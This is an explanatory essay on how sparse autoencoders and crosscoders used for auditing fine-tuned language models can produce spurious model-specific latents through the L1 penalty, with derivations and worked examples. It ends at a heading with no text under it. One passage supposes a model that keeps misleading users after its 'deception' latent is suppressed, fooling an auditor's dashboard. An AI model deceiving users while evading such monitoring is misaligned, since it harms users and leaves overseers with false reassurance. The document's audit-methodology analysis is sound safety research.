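# When sparse dictionary methods manufacture spurious features and differences

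## Sparse dictionaries, crosscoders and what makes a latent spurious

Sparse dictionary methods split a neural network's internal activity into a long list of parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers then try to name what each part represents, such as a language, a topic or a tendency to refuse certain requests. The best-known method, the sparse autoencoder, works on one model. The crosscoder extends it to two models and separates the parts that both have from those that only one has. This makes it attractive for auditing the effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data to change how a model behaves. By comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, a developer can in principle see what the training added and what it removed.

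This reading is sometimes wrong because both methods use a rule that keeps the number of active parts low. That rule alone can produce parts, and differences between models, that the networks do not contain.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) compares five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose activations have either 3,584 or 4,096 entries.

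Single entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the whole space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a concept can correspond to a fixed direction. Projecting an activation onto that direction then roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour toward the concept. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists many representations that are not linear. A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents, along a single direction or in some other way.

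A model probably has more features than its activation vectors have entries. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and a model can use those if few of its features are present at once. This superposition hypothesis would explain why single entries look muddled, since each one would take part in many features. Barez and colleagues caution that it is still a hypothesis for large language models, because muddled entries can arise even when a network has enough room for all its features.

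### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few features out of a very long list, one can try to learn the list from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a set of non-negative numbers, one for each entry $j$ in a dictionary:

$$f_j(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

Here $e_j$ is a learned vector, $b_j$ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_j$, plus a constant:

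$$\hat h = \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j + b^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

A *latent* is one unit of the dictionary, with its activation $f_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$. Latents are learned by the SAE, and it is an empirical question whether a given latent captures a *feature*, which is something the model has. According to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on how researchers label latents, dictionaries typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, many more than the activation has entries.

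With so many latents, there are endless ways to rebuild an activation. Training narrows the choice by minimising a loss with two terms, averaged over a large body of text:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(h)\, \lVert d_j \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each latent's contribution and is weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of active latents, known as L0. But that count does not change when an activation shrinks a little, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and they penalize the summed size of the contributions instead.

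The factor $\lVert d_j \rVert$, the length of the decoder direction, prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or switching off any latent. Some SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder length at one instead.

The L1 penalty comes from a regression method called the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced under that name in 1996. Ordinary regression explains an outcome $y$ by a weighted sum of candidate variables, the columns of a matrix $X$, and usually gives every candidate some weight. The lasso instead minimises $\lVert y - Xb \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |b_k|$. If the candidates are uncorrelated and of unit length, this moves every ordinary regression weight toward zero by $\lambda/2$, and any weight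 smaller than that in magnitude becomes exactly zero. So the lasso selects variables, but it also underestimates the weights of the ones it keeps. Finding an SAE's latent activations with its dictionary held fixed is nearly the same problem. The activation being reconstructed corresponds to $y$, the decoder directions to the candidate variables, and the latent activations to the weights, except that they cannot be negative. Older dictionary methods solved this problem separately for each data point. Barez and colleagues explain that this is too slow for modern language models, so the SAE's encoder predicts the answer in one step. Unlike the lasso, an SAE also has to learn the candidate variables.

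### Two models in one dictionary

Comparing two models' internal representations is called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), introduced crosscoders. It traces model diffing to an OpenAI team that proposed it in 2018 to make safety audits easier, because an auditor could concentrate on what had changed since an earlier model passed review. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, whereas training a separate SAE on each would produce two dictionaries whose entries somebody would have to match up.

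Take a base model, fresh from training on general text, and the chat model that a developer made from it by fine-tuning. The researcher runs the same text $x$ through both and records their activations at the same layer, $h^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $h^{\mathrm{chat}}$. The encoder reads the two together and produces one number per latent:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j^{\mathrm{base}} \cdot h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + e_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \cdot h^{\mathrm{chat}}(x) + b_j)$$

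Each latent $j$ has two decoder directions, $d_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$. The crosscoder reconstructs the base activation from the base directions and the chat activation from the chat directions, using the same latent activation $f_j(x)$ for both. Because $f_j(x)$ is shared, a latent can be present in one model and absent from the other only through its decoders. If its base decoder has length zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base reconstruction, however strongly it fires.

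The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and a penalty:

$$L = \lVert h^{\mathrm{base}} - \hat h^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\mathrm{chat}} - \hat h^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left( \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

The most important part of this formula is the bracket at the end, which is the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths. If we instead concatenated the two activations and trained an ordinary SAE on the result, the formula would be the same except that the bracket would become $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert^2}$.

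Suppose a latent has a chat decoder of length 4 and a base decoder of length 3. The bracketed term is then 7 in the crosscoder and 5 in the glued SAE. Deleting the base decoder reduces both to 4, a drop of 3 for the crosscoder but only 1 for the glued SAE. The crosscoder's loss therefore rewards confining a latent to one model much more strongly.

Anthropic's researchers deliberately chose to add the norms separately. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note from the same team, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues write that this encourages exclusive latents, while computing one norm over both models does not produce them. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and the number of active latents, and recommend it when nobody is looking for model-specific structure. The standard crosscoder therefore accepts a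 somewhat worse description of the activations in return for latents that divide neatly between models. The loss cannot guarantee that these divisions match actual differences between the models.

### Scoring a latent by its decoder lengths

To decide which model a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoders. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define the relative norm difference as

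$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

The score is 0.5 when the decoders are equally long, 1 when the base decoder is zero, and 0 when the chat decoder is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent *chat-only* from 0.9 to 1, *shared* from 0.4 to 0.6 and *base-only* from 0 to 0.1. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base decoder up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

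*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) divide by the sum of the two lengths instead of the larger one. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. The latent with a base decoder one fifth as long scores 0.9 on the first formula but 0.83 on the second. To score 0.9 on the second, its base decoder would have to be one ninth as long. Counts of "model-specific latents" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which formula each paper used.

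The cutoffs also vary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.05 and 0.95. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two different architectures, counts every latent below 0.3 as exclusive to one of them. On either formula, the 0.3 cutoff includes latents whose decoder in the other model is 40 percent as long. These cutoffs are conventions, and none is based on a measurement of where real exclusivity begins.

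The midpoint doesn't have a fixed meaning either. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model in their comparison had larger activations overall, which shifted the whole distribution of scores toward the chat side. The score also doesn't measure direction. In the comparison of architectures just mentioned, many latents in the shared range had two decoders that pointed in unrelated directions, and some had decoders that pointed in exactly opposite ones. Equal lengths therefore show that a latent helps to rebuild both models, but not that it represents the same thing in each.

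### Three peaks

The first such comparison was between Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, and its base model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of both models and plotted the latents' relative decoder lengths. The latents formed three well-separated groups: a large one in the middle and a small one at each end, each with between four and five thousand latents. The researchers interpreted the middle group as features shared by both models and the outer groups as features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning.

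This picture is appealing because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so one would expect it to change little, and about 99 percent of the dictionary was common to both models. Some of the examples also fit, since the latents specific to the base model included some for conversations between a human and an assistant of a kind that Claude's training discourages.

The note also cautioned that its results should be treated like a talk at a lab meeting and that its examples were cherry-picked. It reported that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable. This should have been more worrying than it seemed, because the method was designed to find those latents.

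Three peaks do not prove that a crosscoder has found real differences between two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built artificial activations for two hypothetical models, using some concepts that were shared and others that were exclusive to one model. A crosscoder trained on these activations produced three peaks, so real differences can produce the pattern. But a penalty that pushes short decoder vectors to zero can also fill the outer peaks without real differences. Minder and colleagues found the same separation when they compared Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with its chat version, and concluded that the loss function had produced it. In both comparisons, the size of an outer peak is at best an upper estimate of how many differences the crosscoder found.

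### What can be wrong with a latent

Calling a latent "spurious" can mean several things, and an auditor who mixes them up will run the wrong check.

A latent can represent a real concept but wrongly appear specific to one model. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can cause this. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty drives a latent's base decoder to zero although the base model contains the concept. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder stores a shared concept as separate latents for each model. Such latents may still fire on the right texts and have labels that fit.

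Attribution is often an auditor's main goal. Wu and Che describe an auditor who finds that a new model refuses requests unevenly across groups and needs to know whether this behavior is generic, common to a family of models or peculiar to this one, because each calls for a different repair. Suppose a latent that fires when the model flatters a user appears to be chat-only, but the base model already had the same concept. The developer would naturally respond by cleaning up the fine-tuning data, which may be the wrong stage of training to repair.

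Fine-tuning can change when a model uses a concept without changing the concept itself. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish this shift from a new concept, so even a correct "chat-only" label doesn't establish whether training created a concept or changed when the model uses an existing one.

A latent can also match no feature in either model and serve only to reduce the loss. Jiralerspong and Bricken could observe this directly because they generated activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one of two artificial models. Some of the latents that their crosscoders wrongly presented as exclusive stood for shared concepts, and others corresponded to no concept at all. Good reconstruction does not prevent this. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that, on artificial data with known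 features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

The underlying problem is identifiability, or whether the data single out one correct dictionary. They can when the true directions are close to perpendicular, but when the directions overlap a good deal, different sparse combinations can add up to the same activation. Barez and colleagues think such overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. The model-specific latents in real crosscoders may have this problem. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that they fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. An auditor who assumes such a latent represents a single real feature may spend days explaining a mixture, or build a monitor on it that doesn't track any specific feature.

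Finally, a latent can capture a real feature in the right model and still be unrelated to the behaviour someone attributes to it. Training an SAE or a crosscoder produces numbers and directions without names. As *DECODE* describes, a language model usually adds the names later by writing a short explanation for each latent, because no one can inspect tens of thousands by hand. A latent labelled "deception" might respond to stories in which somebody lies but play no part when the model itself misleads a user.

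Wu and Che therefore treat automatic names as hypotheses, and do not take a latent's firing on a prompt as sufficient evidence that it matters there. The usual way to test a latent is to intervene on it. According to Barez and colleagues, removing the latent's contribution should remove the behaviour, activating it alone should produce the behaviour, and neither should affect other concepts. Kassem and colleagues follow this approach with models that researchers had deliberately trained to show some odd behaviour. They take the three latents with the most lopsided decoders, add or subtract each one's direction while the model is writing, and check whether the behaviour appears or disappears. A mistake here is perhaps the most dangerous kind for an auditor, because it can give false reassurance. A developer could suppress the "deception" latent and see no more deception reported on the dashboard,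 while the model misleads people as before.

Steering the chat model with a latent can show that the latent's direction affects the model's behaviour, but not that fine-tuning introduced the concept. The result would be the same if the base model contained the identical direction, so one has to look for the concept in the base model too.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept more false alarms, since overlooking a dangerous change is worse than flagging a harmless one. That is reasonable as long as someone can follow up every flag. The Claude comparison had four or five thousand candidates on each side, too many to check by hand. When most of the candidates are false alarms, an auditor with the list may be almost as likely to miss the one latent that matters as an auditor without it.

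## How an L1 penalty erases a latent from one of two models

Complete Shrinkage is an extreme case of an error that researchers first found in ordinary SAEs, where the L1 penalty makes a latent's contribution too small. In a single model this is mostly a minor problem, since the latent still fires on much the same texts. It is more serious in a crosscoder, because researchers use the length of a latent's decoder as evidence of which model has the concept.

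### Shrinkage in a single model

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, explain the error with about the smallest example possible. Suppose the activation is a single number, equal to 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise. The SAE has one latent with a decoder of length one, and the latent fires with strength $a$ when the concept is present. Setting $a = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction, but training minimises

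$$(1 - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

and the minimum is at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the SAE rebuilds one half instead of one. A concept of any other strength also loses $\lambda/2$, or disappears if it is weaker than that, just like a weight in the lasso. How often the concept occurs makes no difference, because a rarer concept counts for less in the error and in the penalty alike.

To see whether this happens in practice, Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on all six layers of Pythia-70m, a very small open language model. In the first five layers the reconstructions were on average only 84 to 89 percent as long as the original activations. That figure somewhat overstates the problem. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, an imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than the original even without any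 shrinkage. They instead compute

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat h \cdot h]}$$

which is 1 when no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions and below 1 when they are too small. Ordinary SAEs still scored below 1 on this measure, and they scored lower as the penalty grew.

Researchers tried several repairs in early 2024. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes how Adam Jermyn and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty, which rises like L1 for weak activations but flattens out for strong ones, so it barely shrinks them. Their SAEs reconstructed more with fewer active latents, but many latents fired very often, some on more than 10 percent of inputs, and were much harder to interpret, so the team gave up on tanh. Wright and Sharkey instead kept the L1 penalty for the main training, then froze the encoder and trained the decoder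 and a scaling factor for each latent without the penalty. This cut the squared error by 9 percent and recovered 24 percent of the predictive performance that Pythia lost when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues went further by splitting the encoder into two parts, one that decides whether a latent is active and another that estimates how strongly. They applied the penalty only to the first part. Their Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ of about 1 and needed roughly half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. To test how much of this gain came from removing shrinkage, they took an ordinary SAE, froze its directions and let it relearn only the activation strengths. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. So the L1 penalty had also led the ordinary SAE to learn worse directions, which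 rescaling could not fix.

A crosscoder has a further difficulty. Once the penalty has driven a decoder to zero, there is nothing left to rescale.

### The best decoder for one model

A crosscoder's latent differs between the two models only in its decoders. We can calculate what the penalty does to a decoder if we hold the shared activation $f$ fixed. Take one latent in one model, and let $h$ be the part of the model's activation that remains after subtracting the decoder's constant term and the contributions of all other latents. The best decoder $d$ minimises

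$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h - f d \rVert^2 + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[f]\, \lVert d \rVert$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. Write $c = \mathbb{E}[f h]$. This vector averages $h$ over all texts, with more weight where the latent fires strongly, so it is long if the model's activation consistently points one way when the latent fires. Multiplying out the square gives

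$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h \rVert^2 - c \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]\, \lVert d \rVert^2 + \mu\, \mathbb{E}[f]\, \lVert d \rVert$$

Only the term $c \cdot d$ depends on the decoder's direction, and for any given length it is largest when $d$ points along $c$. That leaves the length, $t$. Apart from a constant, the loss is now $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,t^2 - (\lVert c \rVert - \mu\mathbb{E}[f])\,t$, a parabola whose lowest point is at $t = (\lVert c \rVert - \mu\mathbb{E}[f])/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. If this is negative, the best permissible length is zero. Putting direction and length together,

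$$d = \left(1 - \frac{\mu\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{\lVert c \rVert}\right)_{+} \frac{c}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}$$

where the subscript plus means that negative values become zero. The fraction on the right is the decoder that ordinary least squares would give, and the bracket is the effect of the penalty. The decoder is exactly zero whenever $\lVert c \rVert \le \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f]$.

The penalty can shrink a useful decoder to exactly zero instead of just making it very short. Lengthening the decoder from zero by a tiny amount $\delta$ reduces the error term by about $\lVert c \rVert \delta$ and raises the penalty by $\mu\mathbb{E}[f]\delta$. If the penalty rises by more than the error falls, the loss increases, so the decoder stays at zero. A penalty on the squared length would not do this, because near zero it would be proportional to $\delta^2$, which is negligible for small steps.

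Statisticians know this formula from the group lasso. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, were interested in regressions where one factor needs several coefficients, such as a categorical variable with a coefficient for each level. The ordinary lasso may keep some of these and drop others, and which it drops depends on how the analyst coded the categories. Yuan and Lin penalised the length of each group's whole coefficient vector, so that a factor stays or goes as a unit. For a group of $p_j$ coefficients whose columns are perpendicular and of unit length, the solution is

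$$\beta_j = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda \sqrt{p_j}}{\lVert S_j \rVert}\right)_{+} S_j$$

where $S_j$ measures how well the group's variables match what the other groups leave unexplained. In a crosscoder, the entries of one latent's decoder in one model form a group. The perpendicularity condition holds automatically, up to the factor $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, because the same activation multiplies every entry. The crosscoder simply leaves out the adjustment for group size, $\sqrt{p_j}$.

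This operation, called a soft threshold, shortens a vector by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. Because it can set a whole decoder vector to zero, the penalty can make latents pile up at relative norm differences of exactly 0 and 1, filling the outer peaks.

The size of the subtraction depends on how a paper writes its loss. Minder and colleagues put one half in front of the reconstruction errors, as in the derivation above. Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do this, so their threshold is half the penalty weight, and $\mu = \lambda/2$. Wright and Sharkey divide the error by the number of entries in the activation, so the same penalty weight has a much stronger effect. Minder and colleagues also print their errors as unsquared lengths. In that form, a decoder would still vanish below a threshold, but the threshold would rise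 with the size of the remaining error. The same penalty weight may therefore erase very different numbers of latents in different papers.

The scale of the activations also matters, because the subtraction does not grow with it. If one model's activations are all twice as large as the other's, it loses half as large a fraction of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale activations before training so that both models contribute equally overall, but this can't balance the models for each individual concept.

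### A concept that both models have

Suppose $\mu = 0.3$ and a latent has an activation of 1 whenever it fires. On those inputs, the concept it represents has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.35 in the base model. Fine-tuning has made the concept almost three times as strong but has not created it.

When the activation is always 0 or 1, $\mathbb{E}[f]$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ are equal, so the formula reduces to subtracting 0.3 from each strength. This leaves the chat decoder with length 0.7, a 30 percent reduction, and the base decoder with length 0.05, an 86 percent reduction. Without the penalty, the relative norm difference would be 0.825, below the 0.9 that Minder and colleagues require for a chat-only latent. With the penalty it is 0.964, so the latent counts as chat-only.

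The table shows how the score changes with the concept's strength in the base model when its strength in the chat model is fixed at 1.

| Base strength | Base decoder length | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.786 |
| 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.780 | 0.900 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.964 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

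A concept that is equally strong in both models keeps its score of 0.5. The distortion begins when the strengths differ, and at a base strength of 0.3 or below the base decoder vanishes. In general, if a concept has strength $a$ in the chat model and a lower strength $b$ in the base model, and $a$ is above $\mu$, the latent counts as chat-only when

$$b \le 0.2\,a + 0.8\,\mu$$

Without a penalty, a latent counts as chat-only if its base strength is at most a fifth of its chat strength. With $\mu = 0.3$, the cutoff rises to 44 percent for a concept with a chat strength of 1, and to 68 percent for one with a chat strength of 0.5. Weak concepts are therefore the easiest to misattribute, which is a problem for an auditor looking for subtle changes. Dividing by the sum of the decoder lengths, as some papers do, would not help much, because the penalty still raises that score from 0.74 to 0.93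 in the example with a base strength of 0.35.

"Strength" here means the average over all the texts on which the latent fires. A concept could be equally strong in both models when present, but be present in the base model on only 30 percent of those texts. The base model's average would then be 0.3 and its decoder would vanish, even though the two models represent the concept identically.

The part of the concept that the base decoder fails to rebuild ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. Researchers can look for it there, and Minder and colleagues found such traces in a trained crosscoder. But keeping the base decoder reduces the crosscoder's loss very little. At a base strength of 0.35, a decoder of length 0.05 lowers the loss by only 0.00125 each time the latent fires, about 2 percent of the reduction that perfect reconstruction would give if there were no penalty.

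### Adding the decoder norms or joining them

With $f$ held fixed, the crosscoder's summed penalty, $\lVert d_A \rVert + \lVert d_B \rVert$, splits the problem into a separate one for each decoder, so the best base decoder is the same whether or not the chat model has the concept. Each decoder must clear the threshold on its own to be nonzero. In Yuan and Lin's terms, each latent has two groups of coefficients, and the penalty can set either group to zero without the other.

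The joint norm, $\sqrt{\lVert d_A \rVert^2 + \lVert d_B \rVert^2}$, makes the two decoders a single group. The soft threshold now applies to the combined vector, so both decoders shrink by the same factor and can only reach zero together. In the example, the combined strength is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 1.06$ and the factor is $1 - 0.3/1.06 \approx 0.72$. The chat decoder shrinks to length 0.72 and the base decoder to 0.25. Both are too short, but their ratio is correct, so the score stays at 0.825.

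The slopes of the two penalties explain the difference. With added norms, shortening the base decoder by a small amount saves $\mu\mathbb{E}[f]$ per unit of length, however short it already is. With the joint norm, the saving per unit is

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}[f]\,\frac{\lVert d_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert d_A \rVert^2 + \lVert d_B \rVert^2}}$$

which falls to zero as the base decoder does, as long as the chat decoder has some length. The last bit of a short decoder therefore costs almost nothing under the joint norm, and even weak evidence for the concept in the base model is enough to keep it.

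There is still a reasonable case for adding the norms. Shared latents are not inherently at a disadvantage. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out, the penalty applies to them twice, but they also reduce the error in two models. A threshold also removes noise in real data, where even a concept that only the chat model has will show some accidental correlation with the base model's activations.

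The benefit is small for classifying latents, though. Suppose the chat strength is 1 and accidental correlation produces an apparent base strength of 0.05. The added norms give a score of exactly 1, and the joint norm gives 0.975, which is still well inside the chat-only range, so truly exclusive concepts should still show up as exclusive latents in a crosscoder with a joint norm. Yet Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got no exclusive latents from it, which suggests that the penalty creates many of those that appear with added norms. This isn't proof, because a crosscoder with a joint norm might also hide real differences by combining an exclusive concept and a shared one in the same latent.

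### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation holds the latent's activation fixed, but a real crosscoder learns its encoder and decoders together. This makes no difference in the worked example. The encoder could double $f$ while the decoders halved, but the penalty depends only on their product, so the best contributions to the two models would still be 0.7 and 0.05. When a concept's strength varies from text to text, the fixed-activation formula is only an approximation. The encoder may also worsen the imbalance. Once the base decoder has shrunk to zero, only the chat reconstruction influences when the latent fires, and training may make it fire more on texts where the base model has less of the concept.

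A noisy encoder can also shorten the decoder, even without a penalty, because the average in $c$ falls if a latent sometimes fires when its concept is absent. Wright and Sharkey call this regression dilution and expected it to affect rare concepts most. Their measurements on Pythia only partly fit the simple theory. Weak latents needed the most rescaling, as predicted. But the theory also predicted that how often a latent fired would make no difference, and they found a correlation of 0.79 between the logarithm of its frequency and the rescaling it needed. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the error but would not reliably predict its exact size in a trained dictionary.

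Decoder lengths also reveal little about what the encoder reads. *fmxcoders* (2026) examines crosscoders that cover many layers of one model, not two models. Their decoder lengths were spread evenly across the layers, but only one or two layers effectively drove each latent's activation. If something similar happens between models, a latent with long decoders for both models might still get its activation almost entirely from one model.

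Ordinary gradient descent rarely shrinks a decoder to exactly zero, because the penalty's gradient stays the same size however short the decoder is, and the steps keep overshooting. A trained crosscoder will therefore have many very short decoders where the formula gives zero, which is one reason to use a cutoff such as 0.9. Early in training, a latent's firing may not yet match any concept well, so $\lVert c \rVert$ can fall below the threshold even for a concept that is strong in both models. Anthropic's team described a constant struggle in SAE training to keep the L1 penalty from killing latents before they learn a useful direction. The same could happen to one decoder of a crosscoder latent, though it may recover if the match improves.

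Finally, $h$ is what the other latents leave unreconstructed, and those latents are changing at the same time. Yuan and Lin handle this by applying their formula to each group in turn until the values converge. That works when the candidate variables are fixed, but a crosscoder is also learning its latents' activations, and different training runs can produce different dictionaries. If another latent already reconstructs the concept in the base model, little of it remains in $h$ and the latent's base decoder vanishes. The base reconstruction may then be good, and searching the reconstruction error would not reveal the missing concept.

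## How one shared concept becomes two model-specific latents

A chat-only latent can be misleading even when the crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations perfectly, because a different latent may reconstruct the same concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling. Unlike Complete Shrinkage, it leaves nothing out of the reconstruction.

### An exact tie in the loss

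Take a shared latent $j$ that fires with strength $\alpha$ on some text. Now replace it with two latents, $p$ and $q$, that fire on the same text with the same strength. Give $p$ the base decoder and $q$ the chat decoder:

$$d_p^{\mathrm{base}} = d_j^{\mathrm{base}}, \quad d_p^{\mathrm{chat}} = 0, \qquad d_q^{\mathrm{base}} = 0, \quad d_q^{\mathrm{chat}} = d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

The pair contributes $\alpha d_p^{\mathrm{base}} + \alpha d_q^{\mathrm{base}} = \alpha d_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ to the base reconstruction, exactly what $j$ contributed. The same holds for the chat model, so the reconstruction errors don't change. Apart from the weight $\lambda$, the L1 penalty on the pair is

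$$\alpha\left(\lVert d_p^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + 0\right) + \alpha\left(0 + \lVert d_q^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert\right) = \alpha\left(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

which is again what $j$ cost. The loss is therefore identical, although the relative norm difference has gone from about 0.5 for one latent to 0 and 1 for two.

A crosscoder can represent the split version simply by copying the encoder of $j$ into an unused latent and moving one of $j$'s decoders to that latent.

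The sparsity penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two model-specific latents because it adds the two decoder norms. Lindsey and colleagues note that in crosscoders spanning several layers, this penalty approximates a count of latent-and-layer pairs. With two models, it approximates a count of latent-and-model pairs, and one latent used in both models makes two pairs, as do two latents used in one model each. The joint norm of the two decoders would penalize the shared latent less. With decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty per unit of activation would be $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for the shared latent and 2 for the split pair.

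Two model-specific latents can also follow a concept that is stronger in the chat model on one text and stronger in the base model on the next, which a shared latent can't do because it has one activation for both models. If the dictionary has a latent to spare, splitting a concept therefore never has to increase the loss, and it can lower it. The main disadvantage of splitting is that the second latent could have represented something else.

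### A concept that the models use on different texts

Even that advantage disappears in a more realistic case. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction $d_C$, but fine-tuning has changed when it is active. Minder and colleagues write the concept's activation in each model as a common part plus an exclusive part:

$$f_C^{\mathrm{chat}} = f_{\mathrm{shared}} + f_{\mathrm{c\text{-}excl}}, \qquad f_C^{\mathrm{base}} = f_{\mathrm{shared}} + f_{\mathrm{b\text{-}excl}}$$

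A faithful dictionary would use three latents, all pointing along $d_C$. A shared latent would fire when the concept is active in both models, a chat-only latent when it is active only in the chat model, and a base-only latent when it is active only in the base model. But two latents can produce the same reconstruction if the chat-only latent fires whenever the concept is active in the chat model and the base-only latent fires whenever it is active in the base model.

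For example, in a set of 100 texts, the concept might be active in both models on 60, in the chat model alone on 30, and in the base model alone on 10, always with strength 1. With decoders of length 1, the losses are as follows.

| Where the concept is active | Texts | L1 cost per text, either way | Active latents per text, three-latent version | Active latents per text, two-latent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
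| Both models | 60 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total over all texts | 100 | 160 | 100 | 160 |

The L1 penalty is 160 in both versions. The two-latent version uses fewer latents, so a crosscoder that is short of latents now does better with this version, even though it is less faithful. An auditor would then find a chat-only latent with a perfect score of 1, although the base model also represents the concept in two thirds of the texts where that latent fires.

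The two versions are no longer tied when we count active latents, because on each of the 60 common texts the three-latent version needs one and the two-latent version needs two. The split is therefore wasteful under a rule such as BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents. Minder and colleagues expect a crosscoder trained with such a rule to favour the three-latent version, even though it uses an extra place in the dictionary.

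However, the encoder may be unable to implement the three-latent version. In that version, the shared latent has to fire with strength $s$ when both models have the concept at strength $s$, and output zero when only one does. Suppose it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 a + w_2 b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the concept's strengths in the two models. The first condition requires $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and the second requires that neither weight is positive, so no weights satisfy both. Adding a constant offset solves the problem if the concept always has the same strength, as in the table, but not if its strength varies. The encoder would then need other information in the activations to tell the two cases apart. The two-latent version avoids this problem because each latent can detect the concept from its own model's activations.

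### Twin latents in a trained crosscoder

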